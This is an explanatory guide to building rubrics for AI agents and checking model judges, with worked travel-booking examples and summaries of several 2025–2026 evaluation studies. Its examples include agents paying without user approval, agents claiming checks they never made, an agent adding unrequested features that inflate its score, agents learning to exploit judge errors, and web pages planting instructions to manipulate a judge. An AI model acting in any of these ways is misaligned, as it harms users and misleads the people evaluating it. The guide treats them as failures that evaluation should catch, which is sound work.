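| | Approval | Price and terms | No repeated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The user agrees to each commitment before the agent makes it | The agent's request for approval gives the total price and the cancellation terms | The agent doesn't ask again about something the user has approved |
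| Met (1) | The user told the agent to go ahead, an earlier instruction covers the booking, or the agent asked and stopped when the user said no | Both are there and match the checkout page | The agent asks once, or asks again because the price or terms changed |
| Partly met (0.5) | – | One is right and the other is missing | – |
| Not met (0) | The agent makes any commitment without agreement | Both are missing, or either is wrong | The agent asks again although nothing has changed |
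| Not applicable | The agent neither makes a commitment nor asks to make one | The agent doesn't ask for approval | The user hasn't approved anything |
| Evidence | The user's words and the step where the agent commits | The agent's question and the checkout page | Both questions and the approval between them |

*Borderline example for approval: the user says "Looks good. What about hotels?" and the agent books the flight. Not met, because the user praised the flight but didn't tell the agent to book it.*

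The definition replaces a word that each rater would interpret differently. It also covers more than the users' remarks, which were about flights and extra bags. If nobody in the study mentioned cancelling a booking, the writer should check with a few users before including cancellations.

The three criteria are separate because an agent can meet one without meeting the others. With a single mark, a developer couldn't tell an agent that never asks from one that asks but leaves out the baggage fee. Without the third criterion, an agent could earn full marks by asking before every click, which would annoy the user who complained about a message every minute.

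The anchors describe what a rater can find in the trajectory. Without the word "any", raters might score a run with two approved payments out of three differently, because one might average the three and another might go by the majority.

The not-applicable rule affects the agent's average. Suppose that in four of ten runs the user only wanted a list of flights, and the agent got approval in three of the other six. Counting the four as met gives 70%, counting them as not met gives 30%, and leaving them out gives 50%. The rule has to be narrow, though. An agent that asked, heard "no" and stopped deserves credit. The price criterion doesn't apply when the agent never asked, because the approval criterion already covers that failure.

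The evidence rule requires raters to quote the user's words and identify the step where the agent paid. The agent's closing message isn't enough, because the agent may claim an approval the user never gave. When two raters disagree, their quotations also show whether they looked at different evidence or read the same evidence differently.

A borderline example is more useful than an obvious one, because raters would have agreed on the obvious one anyway. The writer shouldn't decide alone how to label it. If most participants in the study think "Looks good" is permission to book, the writer should label it as permission, even if they first read it differently.

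Two people can test the wording by marking about 20 runs separately and discussing the ones where they differ. If one of them missed something in the trajectory, the evidence rule needs to be clearer. If the wording supports both marks, the anchor needs rewriting. If they read the anchor the same way but disagree about what the agent should have done, better wording won't help, and the writer has to go back to the users. The next test needs new runs, because the raters have already settled their differences on the old ones.

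### Choosing a format

A yes/no mark suits behaviour with a clear dividing line, such as whether the user agreed before the agent paid. A graded mark suits behaviour that can be partly right, and it picks up improvements that a yes/no mark would miss. But each extra level adds a boundary for raters to disagree about. If a five-point scale defines only the top and bottom levels, raters must define the three levels in between for themselves. It's also better to start the scale at zero, because dividing a mark on a 1 to 5 scale by 5 gives an agent that fails completely 20% of the credit.

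General criteria like the three above apply to any trip, so their scores are comparable across trips. Task-specific criteria take more work but are easier to check. For a user who has to reach a wedding by noon, "the train arrives by 11.30" leaves less to argue about than "the trip fits together".

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 conversations about health. For these conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, or almost ten new ones per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A model judge decides which criteria a response meets, adds up their points, and divides by the most that a response could earn. HealthBench also reuses 34 general criteria in conversations where several physicians agreed they were relevant.

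Physicians wrote these criteria, so they show what doctors think a good answer contains and may miss things that matter more to patients, such as whether an answer frightened them for no reason. They also concern written answers, not an agent's actions. A user-derived rubric can use the same format by keeping users' general criteria and adding the facts of each task. For the flight above, the rater's copy of the price criterion would include "£138, non-refundable".

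One behaviour per criterion is usually best, but some behaviours are only useful together. An agent that asks "Shall I book it?" but pays before the user can answer hasn't respected the user's wishes at all, so asking and waiting for the answer belong in one criterion.

If every criterion has equal weight, attributes with more criteria have more influence. The three criteria about asking, for example, would together count three times as much as a single criterion about accurate information. To avoid this, the writer can set a weight for each attribute and divide it among that attribute's criteria. The number of remarks about an attribute is a poor guide to its weight, just as it is to whether to keep the attribute. It is better to show users two runs, each stronger on a different attribute, and ask which they would rather have had.

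Some behaviour is so bad that a low mark on one criterion isn't enough. Suppose the travel agent reports truthfully, finds good value and books a trip that fits together, but pays without asking. The table shows the agent's score under four rules.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four criteria with equal weights | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Approval has a weight of 3, the others 2 each | 6/9 | 0.67 |
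| Approval earns nothing, but paying without it costs 3 points | (6 − 3)/6 | 0.50 |
| Paying without approval overrides everything else | – | 0 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the default in Microsoft's service, only the override makes the agent fail.

Penalties suit harmful acts that agents usually avoid, such as emailing a passport to the wrong hotel. If agents earned points for not doing this, almost every run would get them, and the scores of good and bad runs would move closer together. But raters can easily get penalties backwards, because "met" means the agent did something wrong, so the criterion should name the act plainly.

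An override is appropriate when users would reject the run whatever else the agent did. But one wrong mark on an override wipes out the whole score. If raters wrongly apply each override to 5% of good runs, three independent overrides would wipe out the scores of about 14% of good runs (1 − 0.95³). A rubric should have few overrides, and only for behaviour that raters rarely disagree about.

### Trace2Eval's rubric for coding agents

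In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) built a rubric for coding agents and reported how well people and a model judge agreed on each part. The agents carried out 129 tasks reconstructed from real users' sessions. The rubric scores the software an agent delivers, not its behaviour along the way, but the steps for building a behaviour rubric would be much the same.

The researchers began with the reasons people had written for preferring one coding output to another. Missing or complete functionality came up in 58.5% of these rationales, whether the program ran in 33.8%, and how well it handled errors in 26.2%. The percentages are all multiples of 1/65, so there were probably about 65 rationales. Experts turned the concerns into 11 dimensions, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and sorted them into three groups with fixed weights: accuracy (50%), code quality (35%) and user experience (15%).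 They then gave each dimension a priority within its group, which determines its final weight:

weight = group weight × dimension's priority / sum of priorities in the group

Implementing the requirements has a priority of 45 out of 100 in the accuracy group, so its weight is 0.50 × 45/100 = 22.5%. Running properly gets 20% and handling errors gets 10%. Shi and colleagues deliberately didn't base the weights on how often people mentioned a concern. That is sensible, but it means the weights reflect the experts' view of what users value rather than the users' own view.

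Two annotators, each with at least two years' experience in software development, then separately scored the same artifacts (each the set of files an agent produced for one task) and gave reasons. The researchers used the disagreements to find and rewrite unclear anchors, and the annotators scored again. Once the wording was fixed, a third annotator read both sets of scores and reasons, inspected the artifacts and set a reference score for each dimension.

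The researchers turned to the model judge only after that. They first gave it the rubric written for people, but its scores didn't match the reference scores well enough. Over several rounds, they added instructions on what evidence to inspect, how to tell a serious defect from a minor one, and how to avoid counting one defect under two dimensions. For error handling, the judge has to check what happens after the program catches an error, including whether the program silently ignores it. People could often fill in such details from experience. The dimensions, weights and reference scores stayed the same. This order is worth copying because a team that revises the human and judge anchors at the same time can raise agreement by moving the human standard towards the judge's existing behavior.

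The paper's appendix reports agreement on 56 artifacts using kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. The table shows five of the 11 dimensions and the weighted average of all 11.

| Dimension | Annotator with annotator | Judge with annotators | Annotators with reference | Judge with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 0.622 | 0.283 | 0.762 | 0.287 |
| Requirement implementation | 0.303 | 0.075 | 0.532 | 0.188 |
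| Architecture | 0.317 | 0.306 | 0.397 | 0.387 |
| Feature richness | 0.289 | 0.113 | 0.123 | 0.135 |
| Readability | 0.000 | −0.028 | 0.148 | −0.057 |
| Weighted average, all 11 | 0.341 | 0.144 | 0.542 | 0.173 |

Agreement between the human annotators averaged 0.341, which is not high, although Shi and colleagues say they revised the human anchors until it was. The annotators agreed most on whether the code ran, which they could check by running it, and no better than chance on readability. The kappa for readability was exactly zero, which happens when one rater gives every artifact the same mark, so the readability anchors may have failed to separate better code from worse. The annotators' agreement with the reference is higher partly because the third annotator had seen their scores. The judge had no such advantage, but the researchers refined its instructions against the reference and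 describe no separate artifacts for testing them. Its agreement on new work could therefore be even lower than 0.173.

The main text emphasises a more flattering figure, which is agreement on whether an artifact deserved a 0 or something higher. The judge matched the reference 93.0% of the time and the annotators 92.9%. But if most artifacts deserved at least a 1, a judge could do nearly as well by never giving a 0.

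The breakdown of the agents' scores by dimension also looks odd. Requirement implementation is exactly 2.0 points above code execution in all 38 rows, which cover 19 combinations of model and agent software before and after revision. Several other gaps between dimensions are constant too. Scoring each dimension separately would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which suggests that the breakdown was calculated from the group scores. Until the researchers explain the pattern, the breakdown is not evidence of what any agent does well or badly.

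### Why a higher score after revision proves little

Shi and colleagues also used the rubric to improve the agents' work. Other models turned the judge's scores and reasons into revision instructions, and each agent revised its own artifact. Scores rose by an average of 10.05 points out of 100 across the 19 combinations, which the researchers take as support for the rubric's practical value.

But the same judge scored the revised work with the same rubric that had produced the instructions, so scores could rise even if users preferred the first version. The gain shows that the agents could follow the feedback, but not that the feedback matched what users want. The judge's weak agreement with people is a reason to doubt that it did.

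Some of the gain also didn't depend on the rubric. The agents' scores rose by an average of 4.3 points when they received the original request again without feedback, so the feedback accounts for about 5.8 points of the gain.

In one case, an agent's score rose partly because its work improved and partly because it added something the rubric rewarded. The agent had to add a login function, for other programs to call, to an existing service. Its first attempt didn't compile. After feedback, the service compiled and answered login requests, which any user would want, but the agent also built a web page with a login form. The score rose from 47.0 to 98.5, and 18 of those 51.5 points came from the dimensions for interface and information presentation, which both went from 0 to 2. The task as the paper describes it needed no interface. A rule marking those two dimensions as not applicable would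 have removed them from both scores, along with the reward for building the page. The user might not have welcomed the page, since engineers in *The Verification Horizon* complained about agents that did more than they had been asked to do.

The first score in that case is also a problem, because a service that couldn't compile earned 47 out of 100, partly through full marks for readability and efficiency. Under the rubric's normal weights, a program that didn't run could in principle keep 80% of the score, which is the kind of failure an override is meant to handle.

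The study did not have users compare the original, the revision made without feedback and the revision made with feedback, in random order and without labels. That comparison would have provided better evidence, since a preference for the revision made with feedback would show that the rubric helped.

### Nine faults and how they show up

Aich and colleagues also catalogued nine faults in rubrics. Three experts critiqued 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. A language model proposed categories of faults, and the experts revised them over four rounds. The table applies the faults to the travel agent. Its last column is an inference, because the researchers studied the text of the rubrics and not the scores they produce.

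| Fault | Example for the travel agent | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "Asks appropriately" | Raters give the same run different marks |
| Ungrounded verification | "The price is correct", with no source to check | Raters disagree, or all accept the agent's figure |
| Several requirements in one | "Asks first, gives the price and finds a good fare" | Raters disagree about runs that do only some of these |
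| Missing criteria | Nothing about cancellation terms | Runs that users complain about score well |
| Rigidity | The agent must ask "Do you confirm?" | Good runs lose marks for their wording |
| Redundancy | "Asks before paying" and "confirms purchases" | One lapse costs marks twice |
| Hackability | "Asks at least three questions" | Scores rise but users are no happier |
| Misalignment | "Suggests things to do", when the user wanted only a flight | Scores have little to do with what the user wanted |
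| Miscalibrated weights | Politeness counts 3 and approval counts 1 | An agent that pays without asking still scores well |

Having two people mark the same runs reveals the first three faults. The other six can be present even when the markers agree perfectly, so finding them requires a comparison with the original remarks or users' overall judgements.

Asking a model to proofread the rubric is a poor substitute. Aich and colleagues inserted eight of the faults, one at a time, into 60 rubrics written by experts, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, but recognised only 18% of the unaltered rubrics as fault-free. A writer who relied on it would try to fix nearly every rubric, including good ones. A statistical classifier named the inserted fault 75.0% of the time using 17 measurements, such as how many simulated experts thought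 each criterion essential. However, it compared each damaged rubric with its original, and a new rubric has no original.

The average relevance of the criteria was also easy to inflate. It rose when the researchers merged separate criteria into one, because a merged criterion touches on more of the task. A tool that revises rubrics to maximise average relevance would therefore tend to produce the bundled criteria that raters find hard to mark.

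A check on the weights needs no model. For each essential criterion, the writer works out how much of the score an agent keeps if it fails that criterion and meets all the others:

share kept = 1 − criterion's weight / total weight

In the 60 expert rubrics, an agent could fail the lowest-weighted criterion that the simulated experts called essential and still keep 95% of the score on average. This is almost unavoidable in long rubrics, since failing one of 20 equally weighted criteria lowers the score by only 5%. If 5% seems too small a penalty for paying without approval, the writer can raise the criterion's weight or use an override. The formula covers only positive weights, and the researchers didn't study overrides.

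### Tools for revising a draft

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores a draft rubric with another rubric. The second rubric has three criteria, each with four levels. Criteria alignment (30% of the score) covers whether the draft's criteria measure what matters without overlapping. Level distinction (40%) covers whether a reader can tell neighbouring levels apart, and descriptive language (30%) covers whether the wording refers to things a rater can observe. The writer can click on a level to read why the draft did or didn't reach it, and can ask for a rewrite that reaches it.

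Thirty-six people, nearly all of them university students, each wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media adverts and one for student speeches. A third of them used iRULER, a third saw their rubrics' scores on the rubric for rubrics without explanations, and the rest saw only an overall score and a short comment. The final rubrics averaged 86.3 out of 100 with iRULER, 79.7 with the unexplained scores and 78.4 with the overall score and comment.

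This result has the same weakness as the gains in Trace2Eval, because a model scored the finished rubrics on the same criteria that iRULER had coached people to meet. A second scoring method gave a similar result, but its instructions also included those criteria. Two human experts checked the model's scores for essays but not its scores for rubrics. The study also didn't test whether raters agree more when they use the iRULER rubrics, although better agreement is the main reason to want clearer levels.

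Six people used iRULER to write a rubric, apply it to a piece of writing and then revise it. One noticed that the criterion for organisation also measured grammar, and narrowed it to structure. Reading the rubric alone might not have revealed the overlap. Another participant found it exhausting to judge the rubric and the writing at the same time, which is a good reason to judge them in separate sittings.

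Docent, a tool for analysing agents' transcripts, starts from examples instead of general standards. According to Transluce's documentation, *Rubric Refinement*, the user describes a behaviour in ordinary language, such as an agent repeatedly calling a program that isn't there. An assistant then samples transcripts, drafts a rubric with a procedure for the model judge to follow, and asks the user about ambiguous cases. For the travel agent, it might ask whether "Looks good" counts as permission to book. If the judge later marks a run wrongly, the user labels the mistake and the assistant proposes new wording. The assistant can also draft a rubric from the user's existing labels.

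This suits people who can recognise a bad mark but can't say which words caused it. Transluce warns that model judges read rubrics literally and may fix on a phrase in a way the author didn't intend, and labelled mistakes help find such phrases directly. But the documentation gives no accuracy figures. Rewriting a rubric around a few mistakes can also overfit it to those runs, so a user with 60 labelled runs might show the assistant 40 and keep the other 20 to test the final wording.

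## Having a model apply the rubric to an agent's record

Marking agents' work by hand is slow. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two groups of people did about 500 hours of skilled work to label 2,458 criteria, or roughly six minutes per label. At that pace, marking 1,000 runs of the travel-booking agent on ten criteria would take about 1,000 hours. Most teams therefore leave the marking to a model judge and use people to check it. Peng and colleagues' labels form RuVerBench, a benchmark for testing how well model judges mark.

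### What the judge receives and returns

The judge needs the user's request, the criterion with its anchors, and the trajectory, including the agent's messages and the result of each action. It may also need facts that the agent never had. In iPrefBench, the test of phone agents described earlier, Ning and colleagues give the judge every action and screenshot, the final screen, the agent's answer, and the details that the simulated user would reveal only if asked. They also give it the time of the run so that it can check whether the agent booked the right day for "tomorrow".

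For each criterion, the judge should quote its evidence, explain which anchor fits, and then give a mark. This order makes it search the record before choosing a mark, and a program can check that the quotation appears there. RuVerBench's instructions put the explanation before the verdict for coding runs and after it for research reports. Peng and colleagues didn't compare the two orders on the same items, so their results don't show whether the order affects accuracy.

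The judge also needs a way to answer "not applicable" and "cannot tell". RuVerBench allows only success or failure. GPT-5.4, one of the judges it tested, often failed coding agents for not meeting conditions that never applied. A "not applicable" option might have prevented some of those mistakes.

If each call covers only one criterion, the judge has to read the whole record again for every criterion. The average coding run in RuVerBench is 49,400 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that models read), so marking it on ten criteria takes about half a million tokens. Putting all ten in one call would cut that by about nine-tenths, but it can make the marks much less accurate. Peng and colleagues tested batches with six judges on a fifth of the benchmark. On research reports, batches of up to four criteria changed the judges' scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points out of 100.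 On coding runs, every judge did worse with four or five criteria per call. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria and 35.4 with five, which would bring it down to roughly the level of guessing.

Some of that loss may come from formatting errors rather than poor judgement. When a program couldn't read a judge's reply, the researchers replaced it with a random verdict, and a list of five verdicts has more places for a formatting error than a single verdict. A team that wants to use batches should reject incomplete lists, ask the judge again, and compare the results with those from single-criterion calls on its own runs.

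Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes some random errors. If each run is independently right with probability p, the majority of three runs is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For a criterion that the judge gets right 80% of the time, voting raises accuracy to about 90%. But if the judge misreads a criterion and is right only 30% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 22%.

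Both effects appeared in RuVerBench. Using five votes changed judges' scores on coding runs by −0.1 to +4.3 points, and further votes usually added little. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one, because it was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria. Three votes are a reasonable starting point, and a split vote is a good reason for a person to review the run.

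A program should then combine the verdicts, since there is no need to rely on the judge for arithmetic. The simplest method is the weighted average used earlier. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web, arranges its criteria as a tree and marks some as critical. A branch scores 0 if any critical criterion in it fails. Otherwise it scores the average of its non-critical criteria, or 1 if it has none. In a task to find five pieces of furniture within a budget, for example, an agent that finds four suitable pieces scores 0.8 if it keeps to the budget and 0 if it doesn't. The tree can also skip checks that no longer make sense, such as whether an email address is right when the agent has found the wrong person. Critical criteria, like the overrides in the previous section, magnify the judge's mistakes, so they need the most careful checking.

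### Why agents are harder to judge than single answers

An agent's record is long, and the evidence for one criterion may be scattered across it. RuVerBench's coding runs are about seven times as long as its research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and some of the runs have as many as 180 turns. To decide whether the travel agent asked before every payment, the judge has to find every payment and check whether the user agreed to it beforehand. Missing a single payment can make the verdict wrong. In a coding run, the agent may also break something and repair it 50 steps later, so what is true at one point in the record may not be true of the final result.

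Some effects of an agent's actions don't appear in the record. A judge can read a program without knowing whether it runs, or read "booking confirmed" on a page without knowing whether the airline issued a ticket. This may be one reason the judge for coding agents in the previous section agreed so poorly with people.

The record also contains the agent's own account of its work, which can be wrong. An agent may write "I'll check the cancellation terms" and never do so, or say that it checked them when the page failed to load. Peng and colleagues told their human annotators to look at both the action and its result, since a plan to do something doesn't show that the agent did it. They also said not to mark a criterion as met just because no violation was obvious. Both rules belong in a model judge's instructions. If the judge can see the agent's private reasoning, it should treat that as a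 claim too, not as proof of what the agent did.

### How well judges did on RuVerBench

RuVerBench contains 1,615 criteria for research reports and 843 for coding runs, each paired with one report or run. Peng and colleagues took the criteria from existing benchmarks and removed any that depended on personal preference, that combined several independent conditions, or that couldn't be settled from the material supplied. A user-derived rubric will probably be harder to apply, because it may need criteria such as whether the agent asked a question at a sensible moment.

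The two groups of human annotators agreed on 90.4% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.81, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. Of the 843 coding criteria, 698 were met and 145 weren't. A judge that marked everything as met would be right 82.8% of the time without finding any violations. To avoid rewarding this, the benchmark uses balanced accuracy, which would give that judge 50%. The researchers calculate it for each category of criterion and then average the scores.

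The table shows results for five of the 18 judges and the median of all 18, calculated from the published scores. The last four columns divide the coding criteria into using tools, following system and project rules, producing the requested result, and tracking progress.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding runs | Tools | Rules | Task | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 92.6 |
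| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 81.8 | 89.0 | 86.5 | 82.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 82.7 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 70.2 | 77.6 | 83.3 |
| Median of 18 judges | 90.0 | 79.3 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 81.5 | 81.1 |

The judges perform similarly on research reports but differ more on coding runs. Qwen3.5-27B is within two points of GPT-5.4 on reports but 15 points behind on coding, so a judge that works well on written answers may be a poor choice for agents. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the length and complexity of the coding runs, but the criteria for the two tasks also differ in other ways, and people found the coding criteria harder too. Measured against the final labels, the two human groups averaged 94.5 on reports and 90.5 on coding, close to the best judges. That comparison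 favours the people, because the final labels started from the ones they gave.

The researchers identify tools and rules as the judges' main weaknesses in coding, and the medians support this. But the best judges don't follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 is at its weakest when judging whether the agent did the task, and Gemini is at its best when judging tools. A team needs to know where its own judge fails, and the average across judges doesn't show that. The judges were models available in April and May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

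The researchers found two common types of mistake in the judges' decisions. The first was accepting partial fulfilment as complete. For example, one criterion required a set of coding tests to share their repeated parts, and GPT-5.4 passed a run where only some did. The second was adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described a filter for copied code because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary precaution.

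Judges also sometimes replaced the criterion with their own idea of good behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English, the user's language, although the criterion required Chinese. In another case, based on a real item, an assistant rightly refused to reveal a secret key but told the user about the confidential rule behind its refusal. The criterion was about keeping the rule confidential, but the judge passed the assistant for protecting the key.

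Changing the instructions can help with such errors, but not reliably. Telling the model to count a criterion as met only when it is explicitly and completely fulfilled raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Small differences in these tests mean little, because a fifth of the coding criteria would include only about 29 unmet ones, and changing the verdict on one of them would move the overall score by nearly two points on average.

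### Human checks in Agent-ValueBench and iPrefBench

RuVerBench compares judges on the same criteria. Most teams instead check one judge on their own rubric, as Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) did in *Agent-ValueBench*. Their benchmark gives agents tasks in which two values conflict, such as loyalty and fairness, and scores how far the agent's actions follow each value. Every rubric item has anchors for scores of 0, 1 and 2.

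Three psychologists independently scored 100 task-trajectory pairs without knowing which model had produced each trajectory or how the judge had scored it. They had to record where in the trajectory they found the evidence for each score. The judge gave the same score as the psychologists on 91.8% of the 1,080 items. The average difference was 0.09 points, so almost all the disagreements must have been by one level.

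When the judge and the psychologists disagreed, the judge most often gave a 2 where the psychologists gave a 1. The same generosity towards partial fulfilment appeared in RuVerBench. Part of the gap may arise because the psychologists were told to choose the lower score when in doubt. Still, the error matters for a user-derived rubric. If the travel agent gives the price but leaves out the cancellation terms, a generous judge would give it full marks and hide the behaviour that users complained about. One remedy is to have the judge quote evidence for each part of the "met" anchor separately, and give full marks only if it finds evidence for every part.

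Dong and colleagues also ran the judge five times on the same trajectories and found 94.8% exact agreement between its scores. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that its scores are correct.

For iPrefBench, two people checked the judge on 100 trajectories, 50 each. The judge's verdicts matched theirs on 95.7% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.89, and on 97.0% of the decisions about whether the whole task succeeded. A task succeeds only if it passes every criterion, so a mistake on one criterion doesn't change the result if the agent has failed another. Because the two people marked different trajectories, there is no measure of how often they would have disagreed with each other, and some of the mismatches on the other 4.3% of criteria may be their mistakes.

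The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, which was also one of the agents under test and might have favoured its own runs. Ning and colleagues therefore marked all the runs again with Gemini 3.7 Flash, a judge from another company. The two judges agreed on 95.9% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.91, so their scores are unlikely to differ much. Comparing the two judges' scores for Sonnet 5's runs would test for favouritism more directly.

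The higher figure for iPrefBench (95.7%, against 91.8% for Agent-ValueBench) doesn't show that its judge is better. The judge in iPrefBench chose between pass and fail, while the judge in Agent-ValueBench chose between three scores, and most of that judge's disagreements were about partial credit, which iPrefBench doesn't have. It is also easier to see whether an agent booked a table for four than whether its actions showed loyalty.

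Kappa doesn't solve the problem, because Dong and colleagues don't report it for individual items, and 91.8% agreement could correspond to quite different values. If the psychologists and the judge each used the three scores equally often, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa would be 0.88. If one score made up 80% of both sets of ratings and the other two made up 10% each, chance agreement would be 66% and kappa would be 0.76. Only a test of both judges on the same runs, with the same rubric and human labels, could show which is better.

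### When a judge should gather its own evidence

Some judges can open files, run code or visit web pages before giving a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a judge can help when the record lacks information the verdict depends on. The missing information might be the state of the system after the run, such as a database's contents, or an outside fact, such as a drug's current recommended dose.

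In *Mind2Web 2*, each task has a judging program that uses a language model to extract the names, prices and web addresses from the agent's answer. The model then compares each claim with the page the agent cited. *Mind2Web 2* reports that 99% of the judges' verdicts were correct in a human evaluation. However, building the benchmark's 130 tasks and their judging programs took at least 1,000 hours, or almost eight hours per task. The judges also check only whether the cited page supports the claim, and the page may be wrong.

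Gathering evidence doesn't improve every kind of judgement. You and colleagues compared five judges that gathered evidence with three that only reasoned about the material supplied. On one benchmark, the best evidence-gathering judge scored 83.7 and the best reasoning-only judge scored 73.9. On another, the best evidence-gathering judge scored 66.7, slightly below the best reasoning-only judge's 67.7, and most of the rest did much worse. The judges used different underlying models, and the benchmarks asked them to compare fixed pairs of answers, which often required no outside evidence. The results are therefore weak evidence about judging agents' runs, but they are a reason not to add tools by default.

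Tools also make judging slower and more expensive, and the judge may misread what it finds. A web page can contain instructions meant to manipulate the judge. A judge that tests a travel site by clicking through its checkout could book a second flight. The judge should therefore work on a copy of the system, or at least have no permission to change anything.

For many agents, saving the missing evidence when the run ends is cheaper. A program could store the travel agent's final checkout page, the airline's booking record and the charge to the card for an ordinary judge to read. This also avoids the problem of prices or pages changing before the judge looks.

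A judge that gathers evidence is worth using when nobody can predict what evidence it will need and a wrong verdict would matter. This applies, for example, to testing whether a new program works, because different programs need different tests. For most other runs, a team can start with the ordinary judge and use a judge with tools only when the ordinary one answers "cannot tell" and the verdict is important.

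### Checking a judge before relying on it

Suppose people and a judge mark 200 runs of the travel agent on five criteria, which gives 1,000 marks. Every run includes a payment, and in 10 of them the agent paid without the user's approval. The table shows the marks on the approval criterion.

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: met** | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| **People: not met** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
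| **Total** | 197 | 3 | 200 |

The judge misses seven of the ten unapproved payments, so its marks would show the agent paying without approval in 1.5% of runs, when the true figure is 5%. It still agrees with people on 96.5% of the marks for the approval criterion. If it makes 16 mistakes on the other four criteria, it makes 23 in all, and overall agreement is 97.7%. Kappa for the approval criterion is about 0.45, from which the team could at least tell that something was wrong.

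A team should therefore report, for every criterion, the share of violations the judge misses and the share of good runs it wrongly fails. A random sample may contain too few violations to measure how often the judge misses them. Checking the runs the judge failed won't help, because the missed violations are among the runs it passed.

The team can find more violations by searching for every instance of the relevant step, such as a payment, and reading what the user said before it. It can also create violations by removing the user's approval from copies of good runs, though these may be easier to spot than real ones. If a judge catches 8 of 10 violations, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is about 44% to 97%, compared with about 64% to 91% if it catches 32 of 40. Once violations are added to the sample, overall agreement no longer estimates agreement on ordinary runs, but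 the two error rates remain usable.

If the judge still misses too many violations, the team can narrow its task. To check whether the user approved each payment, for example, a program could find the payments and give the judge only the conversation before each one. The judge would then only need to decide whether the user agreed, without searching the whole record.

A second judge from another model family helps find mistakes in runs that nobody has labelled. In RuVerBench, the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding runs. If overlap means the share of criteria that both judges got wrong out of those that at least one got wrong, two of these judges would disagree on about four-fifths of those criteria in coding runs. People can focus on these disagreements, but they should still read some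 runs where the judges agree, because both may have accepted the same partly met criterion.

The checks need repeating when the agent changes. Peng and colleagues ranked the judges separately on coding runs by four different agents. The rankings were similar (correlations of 0.78 to 0.89), but the best judge for one agent's runs may not be the best for another's. An agent trained on the scores may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so labels from before training aren't enough.

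The team should keep its labelled runs as a fixed test of the judge and record the judge's exact version. Whenever the judge's model or instructions change, the team should run the test again before accepting any new scores. If the new judge scores the test runs differently, the team also has to re-score the old runs before comparing agents, just as it would after changing the rubric. When the agent changes, the team should add newly labelled runs to the test, including some with serious violations.

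## Testing whether the scores match what users value

Checking a judge against human labels doesn't show that the rubric measures what users value, because the labelers applied the same rubric. Suppose the rubric for the travel-booking agent has no criterion about needless messages. A run in which the agent messaged the user every minute could still score well, and the labelers and the judge could agree on every mark. To find out whether the scores are valid, a team has to compare them with evidence that doesn't come from the rubric.

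### Why agreement isn't enough

Adding more judges doesn't correct a mistake they all share. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges with clinicians on 50 items about whether a medical AI had shown appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. The two clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47), so one clinician alone wouldn't have been a reliable standard either.

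A better judge doesn't help if its criterion is wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge meant to find false claims by agents working in a team. The judge counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's error. The fault recurred with three capable judges when the researchers scored their labels the same way. It also biased the study's comparison, because it was more common in one condition than the other.

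A judge that makes few mistakes can still rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent A gets approval before paying in 80 of 100 runs, and agent B does so in 70. The judge marks all of A's runs correctly, but it passes 15 of the 30 runs where B paid without approval, because B wrote "as agreed" before paying. B then scores 85% and A scores 80%, although 92.5% of the judge's marks are right. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore argues for checking a scorer on the specific comparison it will be used to make.

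### Four tests of validity

| Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting fresh remarks | The marks match most of what new users say about new runs | Several users raise the same point and no criterion covers it |
| Predicting overall preferences | The run that users prefer usually scores higher | The rubric does no better than chance or a simpler method |
| Telling apart agents known to differ | Scores differ on the criteria where the agents differ | Scores are about the same, or differ on unrelated criteria |
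| Asking the original participants | They accept real scores and reject altered ones | They reject the real scores, or accept both |

To test whether the marks predict new remarks, the team asks new people to comment on new runs and calculates coverage. The people need to be new because the original participants would tend to repeat the concerns that shaped the rubric. The team also needs a baseline, because if the agent nearly always finds a good fare, praise for the fare will match the marks for almost any run. The team can get this baseline by comparing each remark with the marks for a different run. If coverage is 80% with the marks for the correct run and 70% with the marks for a different one, the marks capture little of what distinguishes one run from another.

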